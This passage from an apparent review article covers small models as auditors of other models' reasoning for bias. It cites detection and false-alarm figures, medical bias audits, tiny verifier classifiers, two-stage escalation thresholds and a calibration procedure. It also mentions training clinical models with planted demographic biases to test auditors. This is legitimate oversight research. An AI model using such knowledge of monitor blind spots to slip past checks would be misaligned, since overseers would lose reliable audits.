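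The tendency to overlook gaps probably carries over to detecting cognitive bias, because premature closure and base-rate neglect leave the same kind of gap as a missing case in a proof. In one *Hard2Verify* example, a model with 36 billion parameters approved a proof by cases that had left out a case.

Small checkers don't always err towards approval, however. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automatic checkers, cites a 7-billion-parameter model that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. The larger model isn't always the better auditor, either. When *C2-Faith* (2026) planted faulty steps in reasoning traces, DeepSeek-V3.1 detected 94.7% of them but also flagged 29.6% of sound steps, while o4-mini detected 92.0% and flagged only 10.4%. When the models had to search whole traces for an error, they flagged 40% to 55% of the flawless ones.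 Audits usually cover whole traces, so false-alarm rates for single steps may be too optimistic.

The main difference between the two fields is that a bias, unlike a mathematical error, may leave no sign in the text. Duzan and Stickland's results support this. In the everyday choices, they replaced a plain remark about an option with a chain of facts that the model had to connect in its trace. Detection rose from 12% to 51%, but the auditor still missed about half of the changed choices.

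Base-rate problems with stated numbers are therefore the most promising use for a small auditor. A correct trace has to use the base rate, so the auditor could use the repair prompt to redo the calculation with the base rate and flag the trace if the answer changes. But small models often get these problems wrong themselves when the numbers are in a story. Anchoring is harder to audit because every step in setting a budget may be defensible even when the total is biased towards an irrelevant number. Developers also can't choose an auditor by how well it resists anchors, since *Chain-of-Models* found that a resistant model can be a poor auditor.

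### Cheaper auditors of medical models

Ansari, Fanous and colleagues, in *Using Large Language Models to Audit Model Healthcare Biases*, tested whether cheaper models could find bias in medical answers. They studied social bias, meaning discrimination or stereotypes based on identity, and not errors such as anchoring. Their 1,146 answers came from GPT-3.5 and two versions of GPT-4, and clinical reviewers had labelled 72 of them as biased. Each auditor wrote a critique of an answer and then gave its verdict. These are the results for GPT-4 without internet access:

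| Auditor | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.1% | 10.6% | 22.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.3% | 15.2% | 13.0% |
| o1-mini | 33.8% | 7.3% | 17.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 26.0% | 9.9% | 12.6% |

Ansari and colleagues recommend smaller models when it matters most that flags are right. In their overall figures for GPT-4's answers, 26.3% of o1-mini's flags were right, compared with 20.3% of GPT-4o's, although the table shows the opposite order. They found no significant difference between the two auditors, but their test compared the mix of right and wrong flags, not the share of biased answers found, which was much higher for GPT-4o. Only 20 of these GPT-4 answers were biased, so the detection rates are imprecise.

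These results may not apply to cognitive bias, because a stereotype often appears in the wording of an answer and the effect of an anchor usually doesn't. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) trained clinical models to have known demographic biases, such as favouring a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis in women. Researchers could build a better test by planting anchoring in a similar way, because they would then know what an auditor should find. But the training can damage a model's general abilities and make its traces look unnatural, so success on such a model might not carry over to an ordinary one.

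### Very small trained verifiers

The fastest auditors are small classifiers rather than language models. In *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons*, Advani (2026) trained a classifier with about 300,000 parameters to recognise flawed reasoning. Its input is a numerical summary of the reasoning trace's meaning and seven simpler features, including length and the number of steps. It runs in 5 to 10 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. On traces not used in training, it detected 87% of the flawed ones, and 88% of the traces it flagged were flawed.

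Three language models supplied the labels, so the classifier learned to predict their verdicts, including their mistakes. All the traces came from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Flawed reasoning was very common in these traces, and 58% of those with correct final answers still counted as flawed. If 60% of the test traces were flawed, the published figures imply a false-alarm rate of about 18%. If only 5% of traces were flawed, about 20% of the same classifier's flags would be correct, compared with 88% on the test traces.

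Small language models trained as verifiers have other weaknesses. *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026) reports that a model with 1 billion parameters sometimes accepted claims because they shared words with the source, and sometimes rejected claims because one part lacked explicit evidence. An auditor that relies on shared words might approve a trace that repeats the base rate without using it.

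### Two-stage checking

In two-stage checking, a cheap auditor reads every answer and passes the doubtful ones to a stronger check, such as a large model or a person. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, worked out when to do this. The cheap auditor gives each answer a score, w, for how likely it is to be sound. Suppose a strong check costs 1 unit, releasing a biased answer costs 20, and rejecting a sound answer costs 5. The expected costs are:

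- 20 × (1 − w) for accepting the answer
- 5 × w for rejecting it
- 1 for escalating it to the strong check

Accepting is cheapest when w is above 0.95, and rejecting is cheapest when w is below 0.20. The system should escalate everything in between.

This works only if the scores are calibrated, so that about 90% of answers with a score of 0.9 are sound. The scores also have to be sharp, meaning often close to 0 or 1, because more answers go to the strong check when scores fall in between.

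Kiyani and colleagues tested a version of the two-stage system that adjusts its own thresholds. It also sends a few randomly chosen accepted and rejected answers to the strong check, because the weak check's mistakes would otherwise go undetected. On Sudoku, using the strong check every time solved 44.2% of puzzles with an average of 5.32 strong checks per puzzle. The two-stage system solved 43.1% with 2.87 strong checks, 46% fewer, and the weak check alone solved 33.6%. On the hardest mathematics problems, the reduction in strong checks was smaller and accuracy fell more.

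Their method assumes that the strong check is always right. That is reasonable for Sudoku, but large models and doctors can both misjudge bias. The method also controls only the average error rate, so a system could meet its target and still miss nearly every case of one bias.

Now suppose a small auditor reads 1,000 answers, of which 50 are biased. It gives a simple yes or no, detects 60% of the biased answers and has a 10% false-alarm rate:

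| | Escalated | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Sound | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The strong check runs on 125 answers instead of 1,000, but 20 biased answers go undetected because they never reach it. If it detects 80% of the biased answers it receives, the whole system finds only 24 of the 50.

A small auditor that flagged more answers would miss fewer biased ones. If it detected 90% of the biased answers with a 40% false-alarm rate, it would escalate 425 answers and miss 5 biased ones. If the large auditor costs 17 times as much per answer as the small one, the first arrangement costs 18% as much as using the large auditor on everything, and the second costs 48%.

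The small auditor should escalate flagged answers and not have them revised automatically. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) gives a rule for when revision pays:

share of flags that are right > D ÷ (R + D)

R is the share of flagged wrong answers that revision repairs, and D is the share of flagged correct answers that it spoils. In the first example, 30 of the 125 flagged answers, or 24%, are wrong. At the rates assumed earlier, with half of the wrong answers repaired and a quarter of the correct ones spoiled, revision would repair more answers than it spoils only if more than a third of the flagged answers were wrong.

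*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) used a similar procedure to check results on anchoring. Researchers screened 25,999 records with help from a language model, then examined 155 full responses, including 36 that the study's automatic measure had not marked as positive. Removing the errors they found lowered the estimated anchoring effect for one model, Opus, from 26 to 23 percentage points. The study does not treat the remaining records as free of errors.

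### When to use a small auditor and how to calibrate it

A small auditor is most useful when there are too many answers to check each one thoroughly and the likely errors leave signs in the reasoning trace. It is a poor choice as the only safeguard when one missed error could seriously harm a patient.

A large auditor may also use less compute than its size suggests, because checking an answer can take fewer tokens than producing one. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), GPT-4o used an average of 193 tokens per mathematics problem to check a small model's solutions and 483 to solve the problems itself.

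A developer could calibrate a small auditor in five steps:

1. Run the audited model on paired prompts for each bias that matters, many times per version. Behaviour should supply the labels, because another model's opinion may contain the same mistakes as the auditor's.
2. Ask the auditor a specific question. The prompt in *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026), written for the small model GPT-5-nano, asks whether the audited model would probably have answered differently without a hint. One of the hints is a planted first guess, which resembles an anchor.
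3. Measure the detection rate and the false-alarm rate separately for each bias. It takes about 90 biased answers to measure a detection rate near 60% to within 10 points, and about 400 sound ones to measure a false-alarm rate near 10% to within 3 points.
4. Set the threshold for escalation using the costs of each mistake and the share of biased answers expected in real use, then test it on new cases.
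5. Send a random sample of accepted answers to the strong check, and repeat the whole process when either model changes.

The fourth step depends heavily on the expected share of biased answers. In the blood cancer study by Braitsch and colleagues, the share of traces with a flagged error ranged from 1.7% for three models, including Claude Opus 4.5, to 26.7% for Qwen3 Next 80B. If those were the true rates of bias, 9% of the example auditor's flags would be correct for Claude Opus 4.5 and 69% for Qwen3 Next 80B.

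The random sample in the fifth step has to be fairly large. In the example, 20 of the 875 accepted answers are biased, so a sample of 50 has about a 30% chance of containing none of them. Adding more small auditors does not replace these checks. *Checking the Checkers* cites a finding that nine leading models, used together as judges, provided about as much information as two independent votes.
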